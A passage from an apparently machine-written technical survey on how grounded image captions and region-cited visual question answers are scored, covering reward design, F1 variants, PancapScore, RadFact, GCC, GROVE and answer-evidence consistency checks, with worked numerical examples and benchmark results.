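Zhang and colleagues use six captions, with six attempts at each. In a smaller, invented example, the region is a man in an orange hat who is standing beside a bareheaded man.

| Caption | IoU on three attempts | Caption reward | Localization rewards |
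|---|---|---|---|
| a man | 0.90, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.36, 0.04, 0.08 |
| a man in an orange hat | 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.77, 0.68, 0.72 |
| a man in a red hat | 0.80, 0.85, 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.64, 0.68, 0.60 |

The training algorithm, GRPO, takes each output's reward, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For the three captions, this gives −1.41, 0.83 and 0.58. Training therefore makes "a man" less likely and the other two more likely, although one of them gets the colour wrong.

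Zhang and colleagues interpret a low caption reward as a sign that the caption is vague or hallucinated. The example shows that a high reward doesn't guarantee that the caption is true, because a false detail can single out the right man. Their localization prompt instructs the model to return an empty result when no object matches. This would lower the reward for "red hat", but only if the model follows the instruction strictly.

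The localization reward is also weighted by caption, so an IoU of 0.90 gives a reward of 0.77 after the precise caption and 0.36 after the vague one. This weighting matters only when a GRPO group includes attempts for different captions. If every attempt in the group were for the same caption, the weighting would multiply all the rewards by the same number and cancel out.

The mask version's base model writes each mask as a short code. During training, the program scores this code instead of computing IoU. It gives 1.0 for an exact match, 0.8 if the first part of the code is right, and 0.4 for weaker partial matches. This is faster than drawing and comparing masks.

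Training used masks from 20,000 DenseWorld-1M images. The score on DLC-Bench, where a separate language model grades descriptions of regions, rose from 61.9 to 67.7. The separate grader matters because a model that grades its own captions could learn wording that only it can interpret. The score on GroundingSuite, which tests finding regions from text, rose from 57.5 to 67.6.

Accuracy on questions about position fell by 3.2 points. Zhang and colleagues explain that the reward favours colour and shape because they help more than spatial relations in recovering a mask. Neither reward tests whether an answer relied on a cited region, but a later section describes rewards that do.

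### Errors that carry over into the model

An object the detector misses can also disappear from the text. If a GroundCap caption mentions a real cup that isn't on the detector's list, the model gets feedback to remove or correct it. GLaMM's automatic check has the same effect. The Kosmos-2 pipeline loses some objects that the detector found, because it removes heavily overlapping boxes even when they belong to different phrases. For example, a long coat could lose its box if it fills most of its wearer's box.

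Other regions are too large for their phrase. When one DenseWorld-1M mask lies inside another and their IoU exceeds 0.5, the pipeline keeps only the larger one. This removes duplicates such as a person and their upper body, but then a phrase about the upper body can link only to the whole person. In *VoCap*, some regions were too small for their descriptions, because the marked region was clothing and the text described the wearer. In the AgroGround audit, most of the remaining errors were missed instances or boxes at the wrong scale.

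Some phrases have no matching region. In Flickr30k Entities, 20.9% of phrase groups have no box because they name a whole scene, an action, something abstract or something outside the picture. Phrases about weather and mood often fall into these categories. The 2019 method nevertheless assigns a location to every word, including "the". Phrases that describe an absence are harder still to handle. If a pipeline like the one for Kosmos-2 sends a detector the phrase "no cars", any car the detector finds contradicts the phrase.

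A model also needs examples where the right output is no region. CycleGRPO's training included 1,000 descriptions of objects that weren't in the image, and the rate at which the model correctly returned nothing rose from 58.7% to 92.1%. These examples are a likelier cause of the gain than the cycle, which Zhang and colleagues credit, because ordinary GRPO reached 97.9%.

A detector's mistakes do the most damage when later steps treat its output as the correct answer, as GroundCap's scoring does. Requiring several detectors to agree, as GLaMM's pipeline does, removes isolated mistakes but not those the detectors share. CycleGRPO avoids errors in reference captions, but it still depends on automatic masks. If a mask covers only half a dog, training gives the highest reward to captions that lead the model to select only that half.

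## Scoring a caption together with its regions

In phrase grounding, the phrase comes with the image, so scoring only requires comparing two boxes. A captioning model generates its own phrases, which must first be matched to those in the reference caption. If the reference links "a man in an orange hat" to a box and the model outputs "a fisherman", the scorer must establish whether both phrases refer to the same person before comparing their boxes. The score must also account for what the caption leaves out. A model that describes only the largest person in each photograph can draw accurate boxes while omitting most of the scene, and a score based on those boxes alone would rank it above a model that tries to describe everything. Every joint score therefore needs a rule for matching phrases and a rule for omissions, and those rules largely determine which models score highest.

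### Counting object words

*Grounded Video Description* (2018) introduced two F1 scores that later work on grounded captioning adopted. Both count object words, which are the words that annotators linked to regions. Ma and colleagues write the scores out as counts. Let $A$ be the number of object words in the generated caption and $B$ the number in the reference. Of these, $C$ words in the generated caption are correct, and $D$ words in the reference are their counterparts. Finally, $E$ is the number of words that are both correct and correctly located, with an IoU above 0.5. One score divides $E$ by all object words and the other only by the correctly named ones:

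$$\mathrm{Prec}_{all} = \frac{E}{A}, \quad \mathrm{Rec}_{all} = \frac{E}{B}, \quad \mathrm{Prec}_{loc} = \frac{E}{C}, \quad \mathrm{Rec}_{loc} = \frac{E}{D}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here simplifies to

$$\mathrm{F1}_{all} = \frac{2E}{A+B}, \qquad \mathrm{F1}_{loc} = \frac{2E}{C+D}$$

Suppose the reference is "a man in an orange hat sits on a bench beside a dog", which has four object words. A model writes "a man in a hat holds a cup", locates the man correctly and misplaces the hat. Then $A = 3$, $B = 4$, $C = D = 2$ and $E = 1$, so $\mathrm{F1}_{all}$ is 2/7, or 0.29, and $\mathrm{F1}_{loc}$ is 2/4, or 0.50. The cup lowers $\mathrm{F1}_{all}$ even if the man is holding one, because the reference doesn't mention it.

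If the model had written only "a man", with the same box, $\mathrm{F1}_{all}$ would have been 2/5, or 0.40, and $\mathrm{F1}_{loc}$ would have been 1.00. Both scores go up although the caption contains less information. The original scores limit this effect by computing F1 separately for each object class, such as "dog", and averaging over classes. A class the model never names gets zero, so a model that only ever writes "a man" would get zero for almost all of the 460 classes in Flickr30k Entities.

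Averaging over classes is harsh on ordinary captioners too, since those in the 2019 experiments left out more than half the classes. Ma and colleagues therefore added versions that average over sentences, using the object words and boxes from all five reference captions of an image. All scores are out of 100:

| Captioner | F1 all, by class | F1 loc, by class | F1 all, by sentence | F1 loc, by sentence |
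|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without boxes | 4.08 | 11.83 | 13.20 | 31.83 |
| With reconstruction, without boxes | 4.98 | 13.53 | 15.03 | 35.54 |
| Baseline trained with boxes | 8.44 | 22.78 | 27.37 | 63.19 |

The same output from the box-trained captioner can thus score 8.44 or 63.19, depending on the version used. All four versions rank these captioners in the same order, but rankings differed in another test, where Ma and colleagues gave the captioners the annotated boxes as input, with features learned from the correct object words. The reconstruction method then beat box training on $\mathrm{F1}_{loc}$ by class, 54.54 to 52.83, but lost by sentence, 81.56 to 90.76. They attribute this to its wider range of object words, which helps only when every class counts equally. Even with this ideal input, the box-trained captioner reached only 23.19 on $\mathrm{F1}_{all}$ by class, so a low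 score there doesn't necessarily mean that a model matches words to regions poorly.

### Combining wording and location in one number

The F1 scores ignore everything except object words, so "a man feeds a dog" and "a man kicks a dog" can score the same. Oliveira and colleagues combine grounding with METEOR, which aligns the words of a caption with those of a reference. Their score, gMETEOR, is a harmonic mean:

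$$\mathrm{gMETEOR} = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{METEOR} \cdot \mathrm{F1}}{\mathrm{METEOR} + \mathrm{F1}}$$

This F1 is GroundCap's measure of agreement between a caption's tags and the detector's list, so it involves no comparison of boxes.

A METEOR of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.60 have a harmonic mean of 0.48. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so good tags can't make up for poor text. A METEOR of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.90 give 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.50. Better grounding therefore has little effect on the combined score when METEOR is low, as it usually is. The fine-tuned Pixtral model had a METEOR of 0.24 and an F1 of 0.70, which combine to about 0.36. A perfect F1 would raise that only to 0.39, while a METEOR of 0.34 would raise it to 0.46.

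Because the detector's list serves as the truth, a caption can get a perfect F1 even if the detector made mistakes or the tags are around the wrong words. A model could also work through the list and tag every ID. The grounding half of the score would not penalise this, although METEOR would penalise the resulting text.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Panoptic Captioning*, add scores together instead. They ask models for captions that cover every object in an image, each with a box, and their metric, PancapScore, divides the content into five kinds: object names (tags), locations, attributes, relations and the overall state of the image, such as its lighting. A language model extracts these items from the generated and reference captions. A program then pairs the objects in the two captions one to one, choosing the pairing that maximises

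$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\big(10\, s_{ij} + \mathrm{IoU}(b_i, \hat b_j)\big)\, O_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between reference tag $i$ and generated tag $j$, $b_i$ and $\hat b_j$ are their boxes, and $O_{ij}$ is 1 for a pair and 0 otherwise. Identical words add 100 to the similarity and synonyms add 10, while IoU is never more than 1. Position therefore matters only when the tags fit about equally well, as when a caption mentions two men. If a caption swaps the positions of a man and a boy, the program still pairs man with man and boy with boy. It then counts both tags as right and both locations as wrong.

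A location counts as correct if the tag is correct and the IoU is at least 0.5. For attributes, relations and overall state, the program turns each item into questions such as "Is ID 3 red?", and a language model answers them from the other caption. Questions about the generated caption's items measure precision, and questions about the reference's items measure recall. Each kind of content gets its own F1, and the total is

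$$s = s_{tag} + s_{loc} + s_{att} + s_{rel} + 0.1\, s_{glo}$$

The last term has a small weight because most captions contain only one or two items about the overall state. With each F1 out of 100, the maximum total score is 410.

When the scores are added together, good wording can compensate for bad boxes. On the test set, NVLM-72B scored 153.14 in total with only 11.53 for location, while Llama 3.2 90B scored 147.35 with 21.88 for location. A hat correctly described as orange can earn the attribute credit even if its box is on the other side of the image. Anyone who wants to use the boxes as evidence needs to see the location score separately.

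### True sentences and well-placed boxes

In *MAIRA-2*, Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) describe RadFact, a set of scores for chest X-ray reports in which each sentence states at most one finding and may have boxes. (A later section covers their model.) RadFact uses whole sentences instead of object words. A language model receives one generated sentence and the full reference report, and decides whether the report entails the sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true if the report is. It also lists the reference sentences that support its decision. A program then compares the generated sentence's boxes with those of the supporting sentences.

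RadFact reports three kinds of precision:

$$\text{logical} = \frac{\text{entailed sentences}}{\text{all generated sentences}}$$

$$\text{grounding} = \frac{\text{entailed sentences with well-placed boxes}}{\text{entailed sentences with boxes}}$$

$$\text{spatial} = \frac{\text{entailed sentences with well-placed boxes}}{\text{all sentences with boxes}}$$

Suppose a model writes five sentences, each with boxes. Four are true, and three of those four have well-placed boxes. Logical precision is 4/5, grounding precision is 3/4, and spatial precision is 3/5. For recall, the program checks each reference sentence against the generated report, so omitting a finding lowers logical recall.

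If the model adds five true sentences without boxes, such as "no fluid around the lungs", logical precision rises to 9/10 and the other two scores stay the same. So a report can have high logical precision mainly because it correctly lists what is absent.

Grounding precision excludes false sentences, so it can improve while the report gets worse. When Bannur and colleagues removed ordinary reports without boxes from the training data, logical precision fell from 73.5% to 68.9% while grounding precision rose from 68.2% to 74.3%. They suggest that the model made fewer correct statements but matched a larger share of them to the right regions. Spatial precision is harder to inflate this way because every false sentence with a box counts against it.

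RadFact's overlap rule also differs from IoU. A sentence passes if at least half the pixels in its boxes lie inside the boxes of the supporting sentences. A 20×20-pixel box inside a 100×100-pixel reference box passes for precision, although the IoU is only 0.04. It fails for recall, which measures how much of the reference box lies inside the generated one. A box around the whole image usually passes for recall and fails for precision, so reporting only one of the two can mislead.

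The rule can also accept a box on the wrong side. The reference sentence "bilateral pleural effusions" (fluid around both lungs) supports a generated sentence about fluid on the left. But the program compares the generated box with both reference boxes together, so a box on the right lung would also pass.

### When joint scoring changes the ranking

Song, Chon and colleagues (2026), in *Who Did What to Whom and Where Is It Grounded?*, built AnomGround, a benchmark of videos that show events such as thefts, fights and accidents. Models describe the event and the people or objects involved, and link each description to a mask track, which is a series of masks that follows something through the video. The benchmark gives credit for a caption only if its track is close enough to the reference. For $N$ captions, the grounding-conditioned caption score (GCC) is

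$$\mathrm{GCC}@\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[S_i \geq \tau]\; P_i\; c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the caption's similarity to the reference, which a language model scores from 0 to 1. $S_i$ is the lowest IoU among the tracks required for the caption, and the bracket equals 1 if $S_i$ reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. $P_i$ is 1 if every required track overlaps its match somewhere and 0 otherwise.

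For example, suppose three captions have similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and IoUs of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.20. Their mean similarity is 0.60. At a threshold of 0.1, the second caption gets no credit and GCC is 0.40. At a threshold of 0.3, only the first caption gets credit and GCC is 0.27.

$P_i$ is necessary because a frame scores an IoU of 1 when both masks are empty. If a person is visible in a fifth of the frames, a prediction with no mask would average 0.8. $P_i$ removes that credit, but a prediction that briefly overlaps the person and is otherwise empty would still get credit for the empty frames. To see whether this mattered, Song and colleagues recomputed the scores with an IoU that ignores frames where both masks are empty. At a threshold of 0.1, the only change in ranking across the three captioning tasks was a swap between two neighbouring systems.

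Descriptions of people's and objects' appearance provide the clearest case for joint scoring. InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B each wrote descriptions and then predicted boxes, which SAM 2 turned into mask tracks. Their caption scores were nearly equal, at 24.90 and 24.91 out of 100, but their joint scores were 10.98 and 19.31.

The separate scores also miss captions paired with the wrong region. In one video, both systems describe a man in red, but Qwen3-VL's mask follows a man in dark clothing. GCC for appearance first matches tracks by their masks and then scores the caption attached to each, so a caption that describes a different man from the one in the mask gets a low score.

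For captions of the whole event, joint scoring changes the order of the systems:

| System, all with SAM 2 | Caption score | GCC at 0.1 | GCC at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.54 | 33.21 | 18.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.98 | 33.67 | 21.81 |
| InternVL3-8B | 40.87 | 19.54 | 6.58 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 37.26 | 14.31 | 1.93 |
| Veason-R1-3B | 25.20 | 13.96 | 10.15 |

Qwen3.5 writes better captions, but Qwen3-VL has the higher joint score. Its lead is under half a point at 0.1, which is too small to mean much, and about three points at 0.5.

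The threshold matters even more for the last two systems, Veason-R1 and InternVL3.5. They score almost the same at 0.1, where a mask can be very rough, but at 0.5 Veason-R1 scores five times as high. A score at the usual threshold of 0.5 doesn't show how often a system finds roughly the right place, and a score at 0.1 alone doesn't show how poorly its masks fit, so Song and colleagues also report an average over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

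Ranking models by masks alone would overrate those that segment well but often fail to describe the event. Sa2VA-8B, which generates text and masks together, reached a mean IoU of 36.35 for the people or things causing the event, compared with 10.12 for UniPixel-7B. But it often returned masks without describing the event, and its GCC was 0.19, compared with UniPixel's 4.06.

### Extra predictions and overlooked people

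GCC for appearance is an average over the people and objects in the reference, so extra tracks don't lower it. A system can therefore improve its chances of a higher score by describing more candidates. Qwen3.5 scored 27.62 on appearance and Qwen3-VL scored 19.31, but Qwen3.5 also produced 1.40 unmatched tracks per video, compared with Qwen3-VL's 0.43. Song and colleagues report this count alongside GCC, and builders should too, because a person may have to check each extra track.

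GCC can miss omissions within a group. For "three people attack a man", it compares one combined predicted mask for the attackers with one combined reference mask, so a prediction that covers only the largest attacker may pass. A stricter version, rGCC, requires the model to assign each track to a role and also checks each person separately. Each person's IoU is reduced by missed pixels on that person and by stray pixels nearer to them than to the others.

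In videos where several people or objects share a role, Qwen3-VL passed the group check 58.6% of the time but passed both checks only 15.7% of the time. For Veason-R1, the figures were 38.6% and 2.9%. The same problem could affect any format that gives one mask to a phrase such as "two boys".

Sa2VA, UniPixel and a third model scored zero on rGCC because their output didn't link masks to roles, so a zero doesn't always mean poor localization. rGCC also allows models to invent roles. When Song and colleagues required roles to match the annotated ones exactly, Qwen3-VL's rGCC fell from 24.24 to 12.10.

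### Errors in the judge and gaps in the reference

PancapScore, RadFact and GCC all depend on a language model's judgement. In tests for RadFact, Bannur and colleagues found that Llama3-70B judged entailment correctly 92.0% of the time and GPT-4 93.2%. They chose Llama3 because it is open and faster. Scoring a report takes six or seven such judgements on average, so 92% accuracy would mean about one error for every two reports. Random errors may do little harm when averaged over a large test set, but they make the score for a single report unreliable.

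Song and colleagues repeated their main evaluation with a second judge, Mistral Small 3.2. It gave higher scores, raising UniPixel's event captions from 20.23 to 30.34, so scores from different judges aren't comparable. The differences between models in the main comparisons kept the same direction. Qwen3.5 still had the higher caption score for events and the lower GCC, and Qwen3-VL still scored far above InternVL3 on appearance, 23.36 to 14.59. Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since both judges may have learned the same preferences.

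A better judge can't make up for a reference that leaves something out. In one example from RadFact's prompt, the reference report covers the lungs, the heart and the space around the lungs. The generated sentence "Degenerative changes are seen throughout the spine" counts as not entailed because the report doesn't mention the spine. The patient's spine may well show such changes, but RadFact treats the sentence as it would a false one, and any box on it counts against spatial precision.

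PancapScore has the same weakness, because its questions test what the reference caption says. Longer references help, and those in its test set average about 310 words. Pooling five captions, as Ma and colleagues do, also makes it less likely that a true object word will count as wrong. In a domain with short references, though, low precision might mean that the model described more than the annotator did. Finding out requires checking a sample of the rejected statements against the images.

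### Agreement with human ratings

There is little evidence that these scores match human judgement, especially for regions. Oliveira and colleagues collected 2,274 ratings of GroundCap captions, with three people rating each caption. The correlation between gMETEOR and overall quality was −0.07, where 0 means no linear relation. They write that all of gMETEOR's correlations were below 0.08 in size, but their table lists −0.15 for the accuracy of the description. Grounding F1 also had a weak correlation, 0.04, with ratings of how precisely the caption used its tags. One reason may be that people gave the different types of caption similar ratings on average, and small differences are hard for any metric to track.

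GPT-4o did much better on the same captions, with a correlation of 0.78 between its ratings and people's overall ratings. It received the image, the detector's list and examples of human ratings, so a judge without such examples might agree less with people.

Lin and colleagues report that PancapScore has a correlation of 0.60 with human ratings of 500 captions, compared with 0.17 for the best alternative they tried. But the raters scored captions against the reference caption using items extracted by Qwen2.5-14B, which PancapScore also uses for extraction. An extraction error or a gap in the reference would therefore affect both the human ratings and the metric. The result shows that PancapScore applies the scoring procedure much as people do, but not that it measures how good a caption is.

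RadFact's logical F1 had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the number of errors radiologists found in reports, and 0.62 with the number of clinically significant errors. Both correlations concern only the text, so they don't validate the grounding and spatial scores.

Ma and colleagues did ask people to compare regions from captioners with and without reconstruction. The captioner with higher F1 scores won slightly more votes, but 47.1% of the words were ties. Many of the ties were for words like "street", which both captioners located easily, or "stand", which has no clear region. Two people who saw the same image gave the same answer for 72.7% of the words. A comparison of two captioners can show that people prefer the one with the higher F1, but not how large the difference in F1 has to be before people notice it.

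## Scoring an answer together with its evidence

Benchmarks for region-cited answers often report two averages, one for answers and one for regions. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 answers right and 60 of 100 regions right. A user needs both on the same question, and the two averages don't show how often that happens. It can't be more than 60 times, because only 60 regions are right. It can't be fewer than 40, because only 20 answers are wrong, so at most 20 of the right regions can belong to a wrong answer. In general, if $a$ is the share of right answers and $b$ the share of right regions, the share $p$ with both right satisfies

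$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; p \;\le\; \min(a,b)$$

Two invented systems at the ends of this range look identical in the averages:

| Outcome, out of 100 | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 40 |
| Only the answer right | 20 | 40 |
| Only the region right | 0 | 20 |
| Neither right | 20 | 0 |

Systems A and B both average 70%. But when they answer correctly, system A's region is also correct 75% of the time, compared with only 50% for system B.

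When answer accuracy and evidence accuracy are both high, the share of questions with both right can only fall in a narrow range. GoldenViewVQA has 59 questions, and for each one a model gives an answer and picks the view that supports it. *GroundSight at GroundLM 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 that work out to 54 right answers, 44 right views and 42 questions with both right. The first two counts limit the third to between 39 and 44.

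Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, measure consistency by dividing the number of questions with both the answer and the evidence right by the number with at least one of them right. System A scores 60/80, or 75%, and system B scores 40%. On their questions about attributes such as colour, Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered slightly more accurately than the 7B version (75.5% to 73.6%), but its consistency was lower (41.6% to 59.8%). The measure ignores questions where both the answer and the evidence are wrong, so a system that got both right on ten questions and both wrong on the other 90 would score 100%.

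### VISTAQA's joint score

*VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores the answer and evidence for each question together, then averages the scores across questions. Its 1,157 questions involve identifying objects, describing attributes, reading text, judging spatial relations, counting and comparing. The images cover indoor and outdoor scenes, driving, robotics, science and mathematics. A system must answer in its own words and return a mask for each piece of evidence. For 314 of the questions, there is nothing to point at, usually because they ask about something that isn't in the image. The system should then say so and return no mask.

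The answer score $S_a$ is 1 or 0, as judged by a language model. For the mask score $S_m$, a program pairs the predicted masks $P$ with the reference masks $G$ and computes

$$S_m = \frac{1}{\max(|P|,|G|)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \mathrm{IoU}$$

Dividing by the larger number of masks penalises both missing and extra ones. When there is nothing to point at, $S_m$ is 1 if the system returns no mask and 0 otherwise. The joint score, GROVE, is the average over all $N$ questions of a geometric mean:

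$$\mathrm{GROVE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sqrt{\max(S_{a,i},\,0.1)\cdot\max(S_{m,i},\,0.1)}$$

A right answer with a mask score of 0.64 gets 0.80. A right answer with a useless mask gets 0.32, as does a wrong answer with a perfect mask. A wrong answer with a useless mask gets 0.10. The floor of 0.1 preserves some credit for partial success, but it means GROVE isn't the share of questions with both parts right. A system that replied "this can't be determined from the image" to every question, with no masks, would get full marks on the 314 questions and 0.1 on the rest. Its score would be about 34 out of 100, higher than that of any of the nine grounding models Nasr Azadani and colleagues tested.

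The five best systems in the comparison pair a general vision-language model with SAM 3, a segmentation model that draws the masks. GPT-5.4-Thinking came first with a GROVE score of 45.53. Gemini 3 answered more questions correctly than any other system but had the lowest GROVE score of the five. Its mask score averaged 92.0 on questions with nothing to point at and 13.8 on the others, so about 25 of the 35 points in its overall mask average came from correctly returning no mask.

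*Grounding the Ungroundable* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, November 2026) reached a score of 54.65 with a chain of open-weight models. Qwen3.6-27B answers the question and draws boxes, and SAM 3 turns the boxes into masks. Qwen3-VL-8B then checks, without seeing the answer, whether the question assumes something that isn't in the image.

| System | Answers right (%) | Mean mask score | GROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
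| Qwen3.6-27B + SAM 3 + separate check | 60.8 | 52.1 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.4-Thinking + SAM 3 | 61.0 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B + SAM 3 | 53.2 | 39.9 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3 + SAM 3 | 62.3 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| VRT-RL, best of the nine grounding models | 36.3 | 24.3 | 29.0 |

Most of the new system's lead comes from questions with no image region to point to, where it answered 72.0% correctly, compared with 39.2% for GPT-5.4-Thinking. On the other questions, it answered 56.6% correctly, compared with 69.2% for GPT-5.4-Thinking. One reason is that the separate check replaced 110 of the new system's answers to these questions with a statement that something was missing, and 63 of those answers had been correct.

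Ishraq and colleagues also give the full breakdown for the 843 questions that do have evidence, counting a mask score of at least 0.5 as good:

| | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 26.3% | 30.2% |
| Wrong answer | 8.8% | 34.6% |

About 57% of the answers were right and 35% of the evidence was good, so the share of questions with both could have been anywhere from 0 to 35%. It was 26.3%, which means more than half of the right answers came with weak evidence. GROVE, however, was 47.0 for the same questions.

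Some of that evidence may still be usable. Of the 460 right answers that came with masks, 169 had too many, and when a question calls for only one mask, a single extra mask limits the score to 0.5. On the ferry page, a system that cited both the 2023 bar and the matching table row would lose at least half the mask score, even though either region is enough to establish the answer. The corresponding joint score for documents is Strict Attributed Accuracy, which the next section explains.

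### The object in the answer and the evidence for it

Suppose someone asks what is to the left of the bus, and the answer is "a taxi". A box around the taxi shows where the answer object is, but the evidence must also include the bus to show that the answer is right. Nasr Azadani and colleagues make this distinction between masks that refer to an object and masks that serve as evidence when they compare benchmarks.

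The difference is larger for other kinds of question. The evidence for the answer "ten" is all ten things counted, because the number itself isn't an object in the image. If the question is whether there are more tennis courts than basketball courts, the evidence must include both kinds of court. If the answer is that there are no ships, there is no answer object.

A box can also mark the right object without showing enough to answer the question. A box around a car in a single frame doesn't show whether the car is moving. In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) therefore ask each question twice, once with all the camera views and moments needed to answer it and once with critical evidence removed. The model should answer the first time and decline the second.

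Gemma-4-12B, the best of five models without extra training, answered 67.31% of the questions correctly when it had enough evidence and declined to answer 69.47% when something critical was missing. It did both for 44.35% of the questions, and also located all the required evidence for only 21.55%. On questions about motion, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83.23% correctly and located all the evidence for 52.21%, but it both answered correctly with enough evidence and declined without it for just 1.08%. It could find a car, for example, but hardly ever recognised that the remaining frames couldn't show whether the car was moving.

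*Answering Without Arriving* (2026) describes the same fault in evidence that an object has gone out of view. A bed is visible in the first two of eight frames and then leaves the camera's view. Only those two frames are cited, and they show that the bed was there but not that it went out of view. Adding any later frame would supply the missing evidence.

### Testing support for the model's own answer

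Suppose an aerial photograph shows ten storage tanks, and a model answers "ten" but boxes only nine of them. If the boxes fit well, its localization F1 is 0.95, even though the boxes support an answer of nine. *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Answer-Evidence Support Protocol to catch such cases. Its benchmark, G-RSVQA, has 15,027 questions about overhead images: 8,592 about whether something is present, 4,275 about how many there are, and 2,160 comparing two counts. The benchmark includes a box for every object of the kinds each question mentions, so a program can check any boxes the model gives.

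An object counts as covered if the centre of its reference box lies inside any region the model returned. The program then applies a rule that depends on the question and the model's answer:

| Question | Model's answer | The regions support it if they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a ship? | Yes | at least one ship |
| Is there a ship? | No | no ships |
| How many planes are there? | A number | exactly that number of planes |
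| Are there more tennis courts than basketball courts? | Yes | more tennis courts than basketball courts |
| Are there more tennis courts than basketball courts? | No | no more tennis courts than basketball courts |

The rules check whether the evidence supports the model's own answer, without using the reference answer. If an image shows four planes and a model answers "three", covering three planes supports its answer, but covering all four doesn't. Guo and colleagues score correctness separately, and joint success requires a correct answer and evidence that supports it.

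Scoring an answer together with its evidence shows whether the two agree, which overlap with a reference can't show. Suppose an image contains four planes, and two models draw identical boxes around the same three. One answers "three" and the other "four". Their mask or box scores are identical, but only the first model's answer matches its boxes. That answer is wrong, and a person can find the mistake by looking for an unboxed plane. The second model's answer is correct, but a person who trusts the boxes may reject it.

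| Model | Right answers, all questions (%) | Right answers with support (%) | Joint success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.47 | 94.35 | 63.76 |
| Kosmos-2 | 38.08 | 79.90 | 47.12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.50 | 92.82 | 43.99 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.92 | 59.11 | 40.79 |
| GeoGround | 67.38 | 62.92 | 32.51 |
| GeoChat | 60.11 | 49.18 | 29.16 |
| Ferret-7B | 30.58 | 76.80 | 27.58 |

The last two columns cover 9,699 questions, because Guo and colleagues leave out 5,328 whose correct answer is that something isn't there. On these questions, 50.82% of GeoChat's right answers had no support from its regions, the highest rate of the seven models. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 were about equally accurate overall but differed by 35 percentage points in how often their regions supported a right answer.

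All seven models had more trouble supporting counts than supporting statements that something was present. Qwen3-VL's regions covered the same number of objects as it gave in its answer on 72.37% of counting questions. They matched a correct count on only 50.69% of the questions and a wrong count on about 22%.

Leaving out the 5,328 questions helps Kosmos-2, which comes second in joint success despite its low accuracy. The published percentages imply that it answered almost none of those questions correctly. A model that always says "yes" is not penalized on the remaining questions, so joint success should be read alongside accuracy on all questions.

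The coverage rule also accepts some answers with poor or missing evidence. A single box around the whole image covers every object, so any correct count would pass. Separate localization scores help expose this, and Qwen3-VL's F1 at an IoU of 0.5 was only 15.26%. A model that returns no regions also passes whenever it answers "no" to a question about presence or says that two counts are equal.

Once a system is deployed, its developers have no reference boxes, but they can still compare the number of boxes the model draws with the count it states. Ishraq and colleagues' prompt requires the two numbers to be equal. A mismatch is a useful warning, but a match proves little, because the model can satisfy the instruction by drawing an extra box anywhere in the image.

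*Learning Where to Look* (2026) gives a judge model the question, the correct answer and a crop of the image, and has it grade the crop as insufficient, partial or sufficient. This works for many questions that can't be reduced to counting, but the grade depends on the judge. It also measures support for the correct answer, so it wouldn't detect a wrong answer that is consistent with its own evidence.

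### Evidence that something is absent

When a model answers "no" to a question about whether an image contains ships, checking that its cited region contains no ships is a weak test, because a model that ignored the image would pass it. For text, the instructions in *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) allow a negative answer only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. By the same standard, a photograph without ships can support "there are no ships in the harbour" only if it shows the whole harbour.

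No small region can show that an object is absent. *PROVE* (2026) describes a model that scores the strength of evidence in each image patch and treats an object as absent when even the strongest patch is weak. Its results suggest that absence appears as a lack of evidence across the image rather than a signal in one patch. A system could cite the whole area it searched, which would at least show a person where to look, but VISTAQA would mark that as a failure because it requires the system to return no mask in such cases.

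An empty mask also does not reliably show that the model noticed there was nothing to point at. Across all the systems Nasr Azadani and colleagues tested, 21.8% of replies to such questions had an empty mask and a wrong answer, while only 14.7% had an empty mask and a correct answer.

An image region can support some claims that an object is absent. *Absence is Presence* (2026) mentions safety systems that detect workers with and without helmets as separate categories. A box around a bare head is good evidence that the worker isn't wearing a helmet, and a person can check it as easily as a box around a helmet.

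### A supported answer that didn't come from its region

Joint scores can't detect post-rationalization, which Wallat and colleagues describe for text. If a model says that an airliner has two engines because most airliners do, and only then draws boxes around both engines, its answer and boxes would pass every joint score described here.

Models sometimes answer questions about an image without using it. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), three models that received questions without the images never responded that they needed the images. Gemma-4-31B gave that response to 293 of 300 spatial reasoning questions but to only 21 of 700 counting questions.

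The G-RSVQA results clearly show that a region can support an answer without either depending on the other. Five of the seven models gave their answers and regions in one reply, but GeoChat and GeoGround received separate requests, and the request for regions didn't include the answer. GeoChat's regions still supported 49.18% of its right answers, and GeoGround's supported 62.92%. Using the same model and image for both outputs is enough to make them agree fairly often.

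A model asked to locate the region first may still not use it to answer. Wu and colleagues show cases where InternVL2.5 located the wrong region and then answered correctly. The wrong region reveals that the answer didn't depend on it, but if the region had been right, a model answering the same way would have received full marks. Detecting this requires masking or another test of reliance, which a later section covers.

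## Citing regions of documents and screenshots

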